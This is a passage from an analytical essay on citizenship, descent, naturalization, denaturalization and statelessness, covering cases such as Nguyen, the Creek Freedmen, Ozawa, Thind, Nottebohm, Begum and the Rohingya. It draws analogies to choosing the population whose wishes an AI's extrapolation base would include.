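Three days after the constitutional court's referral, the Corte di cassazione (2026), Italy's highest ordinary court, settled a separate dispute in favour of descendants. Some judges had held that a child born in America with both citizenships lost the Italian one if the father became American while the child was a minor. The court returned to Polacco's default, under which the child stays Italian unless they renounce that citizenship as an adult. A lawyer quoted in the Associated Press' *Italy's highest court strengthens citizenship claims by descendants of Italian emigrants* (2026) estimated that the stricter reading had affected several hundred thousand families. The interior ministry, the Ministero dell'Interno (2026), acknowledges the reversal in a circular. The ruling restores lines of descent that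 the stricter reading had broken, but anyone who applied too late must still meet the conditions of the 2025 reform.

### Who counts as a parent

The Venezuelans' line of descent included a woman who had married a foreigner and had a child before 1948. At that time, an Italian mother ordinarily couldn't pass on her citizenship. The constitutional court struck down that rule in 1983, and in 2009 the highest ordinary court applied the change to earlier births. Many people became Italian by descent, though their ancestry hadn't changed, because the law now recognized descent through mothers. Rules that exclude mothers can also leave a child stateless.

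American law has made it easier for unmarried mothers than for unmarried fathers to pass on citizenship. Tuan Anh Nguyen was born in Saigon in 1969 to an unmarried American father and Vietnamese mother, and his father raised him in Texas from the age of about six. The father could have passed on his citizenship by formally establishing paternity before Nguyen turned 18, but he didn't. An unmarried American mother had no such deadline. After Nguyen was convicted of serious crimes, the government tried to deport him, and a DNA test then showed that the American was almost certainly his father.

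In *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld the difference by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a mother is necessarily present at the birth, which proves that she is the parent and gives her a chance to form a relationship with the child, while a father may not know the child exists. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, answered that DNA tests prove parentage better than a deadline does, and that Congress could have required parents of either sex to have a real relationship with the child. The rule excluded Nguyen even though his father had brought him up, which supports her argument.

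*Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017) concerned a different requirement, the parent's earlier residence. An unmarried American father had to have lived in the United States or its possessions for ten years before the child's birth, including five after he turned 14. An unmarried mother needed only one continuous year. Luis Morales-Santana's father had left Puerto Rico 20 days before turning 19, so he fell 20 days short of the five years. The Supreme Court found the difference unconstitutional, but it removed the mothers' advantage for future births instead of extending it to fathers, so Morales-Santana did not become a citizen. Because courts can equalise a membership rule by making it stricter, a general promise of equal treatment might not correct a badly drafted clause.

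Donors and surrogates make it harder to say who the parents are. One woman may provide the egg, another carry the pregnancy and a third intend to raise the child. Andrew Dvash-Banks, an American, and his Israeli husband had twin sons in Canada with the help of a surrogate. Each man was the genetic father of one boy, and American officials recognised only Andrew's genetic son as a citizen. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that the other twin was a citizen too, because his parents were married and the statute did not require a genetic tie to the American parent. In 2021 the State Department began accepting a genetic or gestational tie to either parent, if the parents were married and at least one was American.

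A purely genetic rule is easier to test, but it could admit one brother and exclude another raised in the same home. If legal parentage is enough, the rule depends on family law, which varies between countries. New Zealand's Whanganui River law avoids some of this difficulty by specifying that descent may be by birth or adoption. An extrapolation base that admitted members' descendants would need a similar definition, and might also have to say whether a software copy of a person counts as that person's child.

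### The Dawes Rolls and the Freedmen

The membership rules of Native American tribes are the closest legal example of combining a fixed list with descent. Many tribes admit people who can trace their ancestry to someone on a base roll, which is a register of members compiled at a particular time. This makes the founding group easy to identify, but any mistake in the register also affects later generations.

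The Dawes Rolls are the base rolls of five tribes in what is now Oklahoma: the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Muscogee (Creek) and Seminole. Congress created the Dawes Commission in 1893 to negotiate an end to the tribes' communal ownership of land. Before officials could divide the land, they needed a list of who was entitled to a share. In *Citizenship Board of the Muscogee (Creek) Nation v. Grayson* (2025), the Muscogee (Creek) Nation Supreme Court explains that an 1898 Act required native-born Creeks and "Black Creeks" to be registered separately.

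All five tribes had practised slavery, and the Freedmen were the people they had enslaved, along with their descendants. Officials often sorted people by appearance, so someone with both African and Native ancestors could be listed on the Freedmen roll with no record of their Native ancestry. If a tribe later required descent from somebody on the "By Blood" roll, it could exclude people with Native ancestry whose ancestors were listed only as Freedmen.

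An 1866 treaty gave Cherokee Freedmen and their descendants all the rights of native Cherokees. The tribe excluded many of them from citizenship in the 1980s, but its highest court ruled in 2006 that they were citizens. In March 2007, more than three-quarters of those voting approved a constitutional amendment requiring citizens to have an ancestor on a "by blood" roll, and about 2,800 Freedmen lost their citizenship. Some regained it for a time during the legal fight that followed. In 2017, a federal judge held that the treaty still protected the Freedmen. He wrote that the tribe could keep setting its own citizenship rules but had to apply them equally to Freedmen and native Cherokees. In 2021, the Cherokee Nation Supreme Court ordered the words "by blood" removed from the tribe's constitution.

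The Muscogee had similarly promised in 1866 that people of African descent living among them, "and their descendants", would have the rights of native citizens and an equal interest in the land. The tribe kept its word at first. Three African Creek towns sent representatives to its legislature, and its Supreme Court recognised the Freedmen's rights in 1886. But its 1979 constitution limited citizenship to people listed as Creeks "by blood" on the final rolls and to their descendants.

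Rhonda Grayson and Jeffrey Kennedy applied for citizenship in 2019 with evidence of ancestors on the Freedmen roll. The tribe's citizenship board rejected them because it found no ancestor on the By Blood roll. The board accepted that the treaty was still in force, but argued that the tribe could later change its membership rules because the treaty lacked words such as "forever". The judges replied that the treaty's promise covered descendants and set no limit on the number of generations. They found no Act of Congress cancelling it. In July 2025 they declared the phrase "by blood" void from the beginning and ordered the board to admit both applicants.

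The judges left the rest of the citizenship clause in place, including the words "Muscogee (Creek) Indians". They defined such a person as anyone with an ancestor on either roll, so the term now refers to a list, although it sounds like a description of ancestry. Officials therefore don't have to judge how Native someone is, but the definition doesn't help a family whom the clerks left off both rolls. When the board asked for a rehearing that August, the court refused and, as NonDoc's *Muscogee Nation Supreme Court denies rehearing of Freedmen citizenship case* (2025) reports, called the treaty's reference to descendants "the linchpin".

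An AI designer who used existing records to identify humanity would face a similar danger. A government may have compiled a register to collect taxes or divide land, and left out people it had no reason to count. If the designer relied on that register, the extrapolation base would exclude those people too.

### Blood quantum and lineal descent

Unlike the Cherokee and Muscogee, some tribes require citizens to have a minimum "blood quantum", or fraction of Native ancestry. The Navajo Nation, for example, requires one-quarter Navajo blood. A child's quantum is the average of the parents' quanta, so a child with one full-quantum parent and one parent from outside the tribe has a quantum of one-half.

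If each generation has children with outsiders, the original member's grandchildren have a quantum of one-quarter and the great-grandchildren have one-eighth. After *n* generations of marriage outside the tribe, the fraction is 1/2ⁿ. With a one-quarter threshold, the grandchildren qualify but the great-grandchildren do not.

Suppose a tribe starts with 100 full-quantum members. Each has two children with an outsider, and every later generation does the same.

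| Generation | Number born | Blood quantum | Eligible with a one-quarter rule | Eligible by lineal descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding members | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Children | 200 | 1/2 | 200 | 200 |
| Grandchildren | 400 | 1/4 | 400 | 400 |
| Great-grandchildren | 800 | 1/8 | 0 | 800 |

The decline doesn't show for two generations, and then no one in the next generation qualifies. Real populations don't follow this pattern exactly, since some people marry within the tribe, and two parents with one-quarter quantum have a child with the same quantum. But a small tribe has few potential partners who aren't relatives. A person whose eight great-grandparents each came from a different tribe is wholly Native American but would fail a one-quarter rule in all eight tribes.

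Under a lineal descent rule, one ancestor on the base roll is enough, however many generations ago that person lived. The 100 founders in the example would have 102,400 descendants in the tenth generation alone, each with a quantum of 1/1,024. Supporters of a minimum quantum worry that people with such a distant connection could outvote those who live on the reservation and keep its language alive. Italy's constitutional court had a similar worry about voters in South America.

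A quantum rule is a crude answer, though, because it measures ancestry and not involvement. It would exclude a great-granddaughter who has spent her whole life on the reservation and admit a grandson who has never visited. It also depends on the original register. If a clerk recorded one-half for a woman whose quantum should have been full, her descendants would inherit only half of what they should have from her. Canada's residence requirement seems a better test of connection, though a tribe that the government drove off its land might reasonably object to making people live there.

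### A people's right to choose

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in New Mexico, and married a Navajo man. A 1939 tribal ordinance admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but excluded the children of women who did. The Martinez children grew up on the Pueblo's land and spoke its language, Tewa, but couldn't vote in tribal elections or inherit their mother's home. Martinez and one of her daughters sued under a federal law that requires tribal governments to give people equal protection.

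In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled that Julia Martinez and her daughter could not use the Indian Civil Rights Act to challenge the Pueblo's membership ordinance in federal court. The ordinance excluded the children of women who married outside the tribe, but not the children of men who did. The Court did not rule that the ordinance was fair. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a tribe's power to define its membership is central to its existence as an independent political community. The trial judge had warned that overriding such decisions would "destroy cultural identity under the guise of saving it".

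Tribes have good reason to value the power to decide their own membership. The United States spent much of its history trying to dissolve them, sometimes using membership lists to do it. If outsiders held that power, they could also decide who controlled a tribe's land and government, and a small community might not survive a large number of newcomers. Federal judges may also misunderstand customs they have never lived under.

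But the ordinance was less than 40 years old when the Court heard the case, so it was not obviously an ancient custom. The people it harmed most had no vote on whether to keep it. Justice Byron White, the only dissenter, thought Congress could hardly have meant to give people rights against their tribal governments and then leave them to seek a remedy from those governments.

The Muscogee decision shows that a tribe's own courts can sometimes provide that remedy. The judges accepted that the Nation has a sovereign right to define its membership, but held that it gave up the right to exclude Freedmen when it signed the treaty. The Santa Clara Pueblo had made no such promise about the children of women who married outsiders, so this reasoning would not have helped the Martinez family.

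## Naturalization and loss of citizenship

Foreigners who do not qualify for citizenship by birthplace or descent can become citizens through naturalization. This is an admission rule, because officials acting for the existing citizens set the conditions and decide who has met them.

### Becoming an American citizen

An adult applicant usually needs five years as a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or three if they live with an American spouse, and must have spent at least half of that time in the country. Officials can mostly check this by counting days, but when someone has been abroad for more than six months at a stretch, they have to judge whether the person kept up their residence.

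After a background check, the applicant attends an interview with an officer of US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), who tests whether they can speak, read and write basic English and gives them a civics test. For applications filed since 20 October 2025, USCIS draws the civics questions from a list of 128, up from 100. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS implements updated naturalization civics test* explains that applicants now need 12 right answers out of 20, instead of six out of ten, and that the officer stops once the applicant has passed or failed. The pass mark is still 60%. According to Gulf News' *US citizenship 2025 update* (2025), people aged 65 or over with at least 20 years of permanent residence get ten questions from a shorter list and may answer in their own language.

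The civics test is nearly mechanical, because applicants can learn its 128 answers in advance and two officers who ask the same applicant the same questions should reach the same result. The requirement of "good moral character" leaves more to the officer's judgment. Some crimes rule an applicant out automatically, but otherwise the officer weighs the applicant's conduct. The Migration Policy Institute's *From Last Resort to Intimidating Enforcement Tool* reports that an August 2025 memo made the requirement harder to meet by giving more weight to tax compliance, education and community involvement. Applicants can't know how much volunteering an officer will consider enough.

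The last step in naturalization is an oath to support the Constitution and renounce allegiance to other states. Citizenship begins when the applicant takes the oath, a dated event that is as easy to prove as a birth.

Yudkowsky objected to giving wiser people more weight in an extrapolation base because programmers would have to define wisdom. A character test for newcomers has the same problem, since someone has to define good character. Officials have left the definition open, but that has not solved the problem.

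### Who was a "white person"?

For most of American history, applicants also had to pass a racial test. The first naturalization law, in 1790, admitted only a "free white person". In 1870 Congress added people of African birth or descent, but it never defined "white".

Takao Ozawa was born in Japan and had lived in the United States and Hawaii for twenty years when he applied for naturalization in 1914. He had graduated from a California high school, spent nearly three years at university, and spoke English at home. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Takao Ozawa v. United States* (1922), nobody disputed that his character and education qualified him.

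His lawyers argued that legislators in 1790 had used "white" as the opposite of "black", so anyone who wasn't black was eligible. They warned that any other reading would leave the law to "the whim of the particular judge". They also claimed that the Japanese were white and had "Caucasian root stocks". *Ozawa v. United States, Japanese Immigration, and William Elliot Griffis* (2024) examines how Griffis, an American authority on Japan who had spent decades promoting that idea, influenced the case. The government replied that the founders had offered citizenship to men of their own type, and that the law covered everyone "commonly called white".

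Justice George Sutherland, an immigrant from England, wrote the Court's unanimous opinion against Ozawa. He rejected skin colour as the test because white people range from "the fair blond to the swarthy brunette" and some are darker than many Asians. He agreed with lower courts, which had held since 1878 that "white person" meant a member of what was popularly called the Caucasian race. Judges would still have to settle borderline cases one at a time, but Sutherland wrote that Ozawa was clearly not Caucasian and that "numerous scientific authorities" confirmed this.

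Sutherland's answer to the argument about 1790 is weak. He said one had to show that the legislators would have changed their wording to include the Japanese if they had thought of them, not just that they hadn't thought of them. He took this test from Chief Justice John Marshall, who had applied it to people who wanted to exempt a case from a law whose words already covered it. Sutherland applied it to someone who wanted to be included, which makes sense only if the word "white" already excluded the Japanese, and that was the point in dispute.

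Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Bhagat Singh Thind* (1923), the case of a man who seemed to meet its new definition. Thind was a Sikh from Punjab and a U.S. Army veteran. A court in Oregon had made him a citizen, and the government sued to cancel his certificate. His lawyers relied on the anthropologist Johann Blumenbach, who had divided humanity into five races, and on later writers who classed northern Indians as Caucasian. They added that the caste system had limited intermarriage, and compared high-caste attitudes towards aboriginal Indians to white Americans' attitudes towards Black people. Thind sought admission under the racial rule and did not challenge it.

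Sutherland, again writing for a unanimous Court, now said that "Caucasian" was only an aid to understanding the statute. The statute used words of common speech, so judges should read them as "the common man" would. He pointed out that scientists could not agree on the number of races, with Blumenbach counting five and another authority 29. One scientist classed Polynesians and some dark-skinned Africans as Caucasian, which Sutherland thought would astonish the average white American. He wrote that a Scandinavian and an Indian might share a remote ancestor, but the average man knew that they were different.

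| Meaning of "white person" | Ozawa | Thind |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who is not black | Eligible | Eligible |
| Caucasian, in the classifications Thind cited | Not eligible | Eligible |
| White in ordinary American opinion, as Sutherland described it | Not eligible | Not eligible |

Sutherland cited scientific authorities when they excluded Ozawa and dismissed them when they would have admitted Thind. The Court could have excluded both men on ordinary opinion alone, as the government had suggested in Ozawa's case. Sutherland can claim some consistency, because his first opinion did refer to what is "popularly known" as the Caucasian race.

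Ordinary opinion also changed over time, and a test of common understanding let the people who already belonged decide who resembled them. Sutherland accepted that the immigrants of 1790 came almost entirely from the British Isles and northwestern Europe, but he counted Slavs and southern Europeans as white because Americans had later accepted them as kin. He treated Ozawa's thoroughly American life as irrelevant because the test was racial, yet supported Thind's exclusion by saying that Americans instinctively "reject the thought of assimilation".

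The government then canceled other Indian immigrants' citizenship on the same ground. Thind finally became a citizen in 1936 under a law for veterans. According to Fiero (2021), the McCarran-Walter Act of 1952 dismantled the racial barriers.

A designer who puts "human being" in a membership clause should say whether biology or ordinary usage decides doubtful cases. Otherwise, an interpreter can switch between the two to reach whatever answer they prefer. Both standards have risks, because biological categories can change as science does and ordinary usage can include prejudice.

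### Genuine links and passports for sale

Friedrich Nottebohm was a German who had lived in Guatemala for 34 years. In October 1939, a month after the Second World War began, he visited Liechtenstein and applied for citizenship there. Liechtenstein waived its residence requirement and charged him a fee. He then went back to Guatemala. When Guatemala entered the war against Germany, it treated him as an enemy, arrested him and took his property. Liechtenstein sued on his behalf.

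In *Nottebohm Case (Second Phase)* (1955), the International Court of Justice voted eleven to three to dismiss Liechtenstein's claim against Guatemala on behalf of Nottebohm, a naturalized citizen. The court described nationality as a legal bond based on "a genuine connection of existence, interests and sentiments", together with reciprocal rights and duties. The University of Melbourne's *Nottebohm Case (Lichtenstein v. Guatemala)* notes that the judges found his actual ties to Liechtenstein "extremely tenuous". He remained a citizen, but Guatemala did not have to accept Liechtenstein as his protector. He had lost his German nationality by naturalizing, so no other country could bring the case for him.

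Spiro (2019), in *Nottebohm and 'Genuine Link'*, argues that the genuine link has never been a general rule of international law and has done badly in later cases. The paper's publisher, the Investment Migration Council, has an interest in that conclusion because it represents businesses that help clients obtain residence or citizenship through investment. Still, a general rule would be hard to reconcile with citizenship by birth. Folarin Balogun, for example, was American from birth because his mother gave birth in the United States after an airline wouldn't let her board a plane, and he didn't have to show any attachment to the country.

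The European Commission relied on the idea when it sued Malta for selling citizenship. Malta's 2020 scheme required investors to pay the government €600,000 if they had been legal residents for three years, or €750,000 if they had been legal residents for one. They also had to buy a home for at least €700,000 or rent one for at least €16,000 a year, and donate €10,000 to a good cause. They had to be physically present in Malta only twice, to provide biometric data and to take the oath. Ordinary applicants had to live there for a full year before applying and for four of the six years before that.

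Malta replied that nothing in EU law required a prior link, that the Commission could not say how strong the link had to be, and that the EU's court had rejected such a requirement in 1992. It also said that nobody could simply buy a passport, because its procedure had eleven steps and a minister could refuse anyone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) ruled against Malta, holding that nationality rests on a "special relationship of solidarity and good faith" between a state and its citizens, and that a state breaches the trust of other member states when it grants citizenship essentially in exchange for fixed payments. Malta's checks on applicants did not change this, because they only screened out risky buyers. The Investment Migration Council (2025) complained that the judges had rejected the recommendation of their Advocate General, the court's independent legal adviser,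 to dismiss the case.

The judges avoided defining a genuine link, but "solidarity and good faith" is no easier to measure. Descendants of Italian emigrants could inherit citizenship with no more contact with Italy than Malta's investors had with Malta. The ruling is more convincing about the other member states. A Maltese citizen can live anywhere in the EU, and Malta's authorised agents advertised the right to live in 27 countries, so Malta was selling access to other countries without their consent. Similarly, if several parties could each add members to a single extrapolation base, the least careful one would set the admission standard for all of them.

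### Cancelling a naturalization

The US government can sue to cancel a person's naturalization (denaturalization) if they did not meet the requirements or if they hid or misrepresented an important fact to obtain citizenship. It can also sue if someone who naturalized through military service leaves the forces on other than honourable terms before completing five years. The Migration Policy Institute explains that a civil case has no time limit and gives the defendant no right to a government-appointed lawyer, but requires "clear, convincing, and unequivocal evidence". A criminal case requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors must bring it within ten years. A federal judge decides both kinds of case. People who lose their citizenship usually become permanent residents again, and the government may then be able to deport them.

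The government used this power to denaturalize more than 22,000 people between 1907 and 1967, including anarchists, wartime enemies and suspected communists. The activist Emma Goldman lost her citizenship because the government had cancelled her former husband's. George Luria moved to South Africa straight after becoming an American, and in 1913 the Supreme Court let the government treat the move as evidence that he had never meant to stay.

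*Afroyim v. Rusk* (1967) ended the government's power to take citizenship away for things people did after lawfully obtaining it. Beys Afroyim, a naturalized immigrant from Poland, had voted in an Israeli election, and the government said he had therefore lost his citizenship. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Fourteenth Amendment protects citizens from losing their citizenship unless they give it up voluntarily, although the government can still cancel a naturalization obtained by fraud. The majority thought it made no sense in a democracy for citizens who happen to hold office to take citizenship away from others. The dissenters pointed out that the Citizenship Clause says who becomes a citizen but doesn't say they must remain one. Fewer than 150 people were denaturalized in the following fifty years.

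In *Maslenjak v. United States* (2017), the Court considered when a lie during naturalization is grounds for revoking citizenship. Divna Maslenjak, a refugee from Bosnia, had told American officials that her husband had avoided serving in the Bosnian Serb army, when he had been an officer in it. She later denied on her citizenship application that she had ever lied to American officials. Prosecutors argued that any unlawful false statement during naturalization was enough to revoke citizenship. At the hearing, Chief Justice Roberts asked whether that would include failing to disclose having once driven 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone without being caught, since the form asked about offences that had not led to an arrest. The justices unanimously held that the lie must have played some part in obtaining citizenship. A lie told only out of embarrassment, about something that would have made no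 difference to the application, is not enough.

### The campaign of 2025 and 2026

Shumate (2025), in *Civil Division Enforcement Priorities*, told the Justice Department's civil lawyers to "maximally pursue" denaturalization wherever the law and evidence allowed. The memo lists ten categories of cases, starting with threats to national security and including war crimes, gangs, violent crime and fraud. The last category covers any other case the division considers "sufficiently important to pursue".

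The memo cannot create new legal grounds for revoking citizenship, so a murder committed years after an honest naturalization would not normally be enough. Bills in Congress would relax this limit. One would treat certain crimes within ten years of naturalization as proof that the person had lacked good moral character all along.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Files Record 25 Denaturalization Cases Against Naturalized Criminals* (2026) counts 123 civil complaints between January 2025 and early August 2026. Texas Border Business' *DOJ Moves to Strip Citizenship from 40 Convicted Criminals* (2026) reprints a later statement that adds 40 more by 2 October. The previous norm was about 11 a year. The department called its August total the most in recorded history, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 367 actual denaturalizations a year before 1967.

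Many of these cases involve serious allegations of deception. One man allegedly wrote "no" on a form that asked about arrests, a month after police had arrested him for beating his wife so badly that she went to hospital. Another allegedly became a citizen twice, under two names. Some earlier cases were less clear, such as that of Baljinder Singh, who lost his citizenship in 2018 over an old deportation order. A judge had issued the order in his absence when he was a teenager, after the notice went to an address where he no longer lived.

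### Shamima Begum

British law goes further than American law by allowing a minister to remove citizenship from someone who never deceived anyone. The Home Secretary, who is responsible for security and immigration, can do this when it is "conducive to the public good", generally only if the person would not be left stateless. The power extends to people who were British at birth.

Shamima Begum was born in London to parents from Bangladesh. In 2015, aged 15, she travelled to Syria to join Islamic State. A journalist found her in a refugee camp in 2019, and the Home Secretary removed her citizenship within days on national security grounds. The government argued that she was also a citizen of Bangladesh through her parents, but Bangladesh said she was not and would not be let in.

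In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that she had no right to return to Britain to fight her appeal. In 2023 a specialist tribunal found a credible suspicion that she was trafficked to Syria for sexual exploitation, but held that this did not make the decision to remove her citizenship unlawful. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2024. It accepted that people could reasonably think the decision harsh, but said its only task was to decide whether it was lawful. After the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, she took her case to the European Court of Human Rights.

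A British classmate with no foreign parent could have made the same journey for the same reasons and remained British. The rule against statelessness would protect that classmate, but it also means the power to remove citizenship mainly affects people with a second nationality, many of whom come from immigrant families. In the United States, *Afroyim* would have prevented the government from removing Begum's citizenship without her consent.

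### Removal and security

The case for revoking the citizenship of people who deceived officials to get it is strong. They never met the conditions that honest applicants had to meet, so revocation corrects an error and is not really an expulsion. If the oath made citizenship irreversible, a liar would only have to avoid detection until the ceremony. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche told CBS News, in *Trump administration ramps up denaturalization campaign*, that people who had not obtained their citizenship illegally had nothing to worry about.

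Columbus (2025), in *What to Make of the Justice Department's Denaturalization Initiative*, predicts that the policy will frighten some citizens "without cause" and may discourage others from naturalizing. The numbers partly support him, since there are about 24 million naturalized Americans and 163 denaturalization complaints amount to roughly one for every 150,000 of them.

The security of naturalized citizens also depends on who chooses the cases. Each of them has filled in a long form, and officials with no deadline can look for a mistake in the file of anyone they dislike. The Independent's *What the Justice Department's push to bring denaturalization cases means* notes that a Republican member of Congress suggested proceedings against Zohran Mamdani while he was running for mayor of New York. Judges may well reject such a case, but the defendant still has to find a lawyer. A vague admission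 test adds to the danger, because officials can reopen a finding of good character much more easily than a count of days in the country.

Revoking citizenship because someone is dangerous is harder to justify. Supporters of the Begum decision argue that someone who joins an enemy has broken the bargain of citizenship, and that a government may lack the evidence to prosecute acts committed in a war zone. But a state can watch or imprison a dangerous citizen, and revoking her citizenship leaves others to deal with her, in Begum's case the Kurdish-led authorities who ran the camp.

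The argument from danger is weaker still for an extrapolation base. Including a terrorist gives him one voice among about eight billion and doesn't help him carry out an attack. Anyone with the power to remove dangerous people would have much more influence, because they could change what the AI does by deciding whose wishes are a threat. Fraud is a better reason to remove entries, because invented people and duplicates would distort the result. If a man were registered under two names, someone would have to be able to delete the second entry, and he would keep the one voice he was entitled to.

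## Statelessness and default rules

Shamima Begum lost her British citizenship because the government believed she had another, but millions of people are stateless, meaning they have no citizenship. The United Nations refugee agency, UNHCR (2014), notes in a handbook for officials that most stateless people have never crossed a border. They live where they have always lived, in many cases the country of their birth. An AI that built its extrapolation base from the world's citizens would leave them all out, although nobody doubts that they are human.

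### Asking every state

Article 1 of the 1954 Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons, in UNHCR's edition of the treaty, defines a stateless person as someone "not considered as a national by any State under the operation of its law". The treaty has 99 parties, according to the Global Alliance to End Statelessness' *One year of collective action to end statelessness*. According to the handbook, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, regards the definition as part of customary law, which also binds states that haven't joined the treaty.

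The definition depends on whom each state considers its nationals, not whom it ought to, so the way a state applies its law matters as well as the text. Suppose a statute seems to make a woman a citizen, but the passport ministry has refused everyone in her position for thirty years and the courts have never objected. That state does not consider her a national, however good her argument about the wording. If a foreign official relied on that argument and sent her there, the country would not let her in.

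Taken literally, the test would require an answer from nearly 200 states, but UNHCR limits the inquiry to states with which the person has a relevant link, such as birth, descent, marriage, adoption or long residence. For a man born in Kenya to Tanzanian parents, only those two countries need to be checked.

The handbook also says that a finding of statelessness only recognises an existing fact. A person is stateless from the moment they meet the definition, even if no official ever examines their case. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure for deciding who is stateless, and few countries have one, so in most countries no official would examine the case.

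Some people formally have a nationality, but their government won't protect them. Lawyers call them *de facto* stateless. The UN conference that adopted the 1961 treaty on statelessness recommended that states treat such people as stateless where possible, to help them get an effective nationality. But UNHCR reads the treaty itself as binding only for people who meet the formal definition of a stateless person.

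### Two workable rules and a child with nothing

Suppose country A gives citizenship only to children of its citizens, and country B gives it only to people born on its soil. A couple from B move to A for work and have a daughter, Lena. She is stateless because neither of her parents is a citizen of A and she was born outside B.

| | Parents are citizens of A | Parents are citizens of B |
|---|---|---|
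| Born in A | Citizen of A | Stateless |
| Born in B | Citizen of both | Citizen of B |

Each country's rule gives a definite answer for every baby, and either would work well if every country used it. A child is born stateless only when a family moves from B to A before the birth. If the family moves from A to B instead, the child has two citizenships.

Lena's statelessness can also pass to her children. If she stays in A and has a son with another stateless person, the son will have no citizen parent either, and the same will be true of his children.

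A descent rule alone can leave a child stateless. UNHCR (2026) reports that women in 24 countries cannot pass their nationality to their children on the same terms as men. If such a country relies on the father's citizenship and the father is stateless or unknown, the child may not get citizenship from the mother, even if hers is undisputed.

### The defaults of 1961

The 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness, which took effect in 1975, is meant to prevent such cases. It has 82 parties, fewer than half of the world's states. UNHCR's *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* contains the full text.

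Article 1 requires a state to give its nationality to anyone born in its territory who would otherwise be stateless. It does not require State A to grant citizenship by birthplace (jus soli) to everyone. Lena qualifies, but another baby born in A whose parents can pass on their own citizenship does not.

A state may grant this nationality at birth or make the child apply for it. If it requires an application, it cannot refuse one except on these conditions:

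- The applicant must apply within a set period, which has to open by age 18 and stay open until at least 21.
- The applicant must have lived in the country for up to five years just before applying, and up to ten in all.
- The applicant must have no conviction for a national security offence and no prison sentence of five years or more.
- The applicant must always have been stateless.

Lena could still remain stateless under these conditions. A can make her wait until she is 18 to apply for nationality, so she may spend her whole childhood stateless under a treaty meant to prevent that. If she first hears of the deadline at 22, A can refuse her. B, her parents' country, must then grant her nationality, but it may require three years' residence and an application before she turns 23. She has never lived in B, so she could not complete the three years in time.

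If A has not joined the treaty but B has, article 4 makes B responsible from the start, subject to similar conditions. If neither has joined, she has no claim under the treaty.

For the purposes of the treaty, Article 3 counts a baby born on a ship or aircraft as born in the country whose flag the ship flies or where the aircraft is registered. The United States has not joined the treaty, so this rule does not help a baby born on an American ship on the high seas, who must qualify for American citizenship some other way.

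Foundlings, abandoned children whose parents nobody can identify, need a different sort of default. The rules fail to include Lena even though all the facts about her are known, but they might cover a foundling if the missing facts were known. Under Article 2, a state must presume, unless there is proof to the contrary, that a foundling was born in its territory to parents who were its nationals. Because the presumption covers both birthplace and parentage, the child becomes a citizen whether the country uses jus soli or jus sanguinis.

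The presumption is also usually true. A newborn found on a church step in Manila almost certainly has Filipino parents. The presumption is less reliable for older children, since a five-year-old who can't say where she comes from might well have crossed a border. The treaty does not say how old a foundling can be, and lawyers still argue about it.

For people who already have a nationality, the Convention mostly restricts how they can lose it. They generally cannot renounce it unless they have another or are about to get one. A state may not make them stateless because they left the country, lived abroad or failed to register, with two exceptions. Naturalized citizens can lose their nationality if they live abroad for at least seven years in a row without declaring that they want to keep it. The law can also require citizens born abroad to live in the country or register with it to keep their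 nationality once they have been adults for a year.

A government may make someone stateless if they obtained their nationality by fraud. It may also do so for serious disloyalty, but only if its law already allowed this when it joined the treaty and it declared then that it was keeping the power. In every case the person must get a fair hearing before a court or other independent body. Article 9 forbids states, without exception, to take away anyone's nationality on racial, ethnic, religious or political grounds.

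### The Rohingya

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in western Myanmar. The country's 1982 citizenship law gives full citizenship to members of ethnic groups that had settled there before 1823, shortly before the first war with Britain. It names eight groups and lets the government decide whether any other group qualifies. Officials later recognised 135 groups, but not the Rohingya. Successive governments have called them migrants from Bengal who arrived during British rule, although Muslims were living in Rakhine long before then.

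The law also preserved the status of people who were already citizens in 1982 and created lesser classes of citizenship for some later arrivals. Many Rohingya should have qualified under these provisions. But when officials replaced the national identity cards from 1989, they collected the old cards from many Rohingya and did not give them new ones, leaving them without documents that the state then expected them to produce. Some later received temporary white cards, which the government cancelled in 2015.

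UNHCR's *Global Trends* (2026) reports about 1.8 million stateless Rohingya at the end of 2025. About 84% of them were displaced, including 1.2 million refugees in Bangladesh, many of whom fled the violence that began in August 2017.

Myanmar used its citizenship rule to exclude the Rohingya deliberately. Hardly any family in Myanmar has papers from 1823. A Burman villager doesn't need them, because the law names his group. A Rohingya villager could produce a perfect family tree and still depend on whether the government recognizes his group. A default rule probably wouldn't have helped, because the same officials would have applied it. Article 9 of the 1961 Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness forbids taking away nationality on ethnic grounds, but Myanmar has not joined the Convention.

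### The Dominican Republic

From 1929 the Dominican constitution gave citizenship to everyone born in the country, except the children of diplomats and of foreigners "in transit". For decades officials registered many children of Haitian sugar-cane workers as Dominicans. On 23 September 2013, the Constitutional Court held in ruling TC/0168/13 that foreigners without legal residence had always been "in transit", even if they had lived in the country for most of their lives.

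The case concerned Juliana Deguis Pierre, who was born in the Dominican Republic in 1984 to Haitian parents. The court decided that she had never been Dominican and ordered officials to search the birth registers back to 1929 for others like her. Estimates of the number affected exceeded 200,000. A similar retrospective reading might have unsettled the citizenship of American-born adults if *Trump v. Barbara* had been decided the other way.

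The Dominican judges argued that nobody would become stateless, because Haiti grants citizenship by descent. They relied on the text of Haiti's law, but the 1954 definition of statelessness depends on whether Haitian officials would actually accept a woman who had no Haitian papers and had never lived in Haiti. The Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Convention on the Reduction of Statelessness* lists the Dominican Republic as having signed but not ratified the 1961 treaty.

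After an international outcry, Dominican legislators passed Law 169-14 in May 2014. It restored the citizenship of people whose births the state had registered (Group A). People with unregistered births (Group B) had to register as foreigners and then apply for naturalization in the country where they were born. Fewer than 9,000 registered before the deadline. UNHCR counts 799 people naturalized by this route, 450 of whom obtained Dominican birth certificates in 2025.

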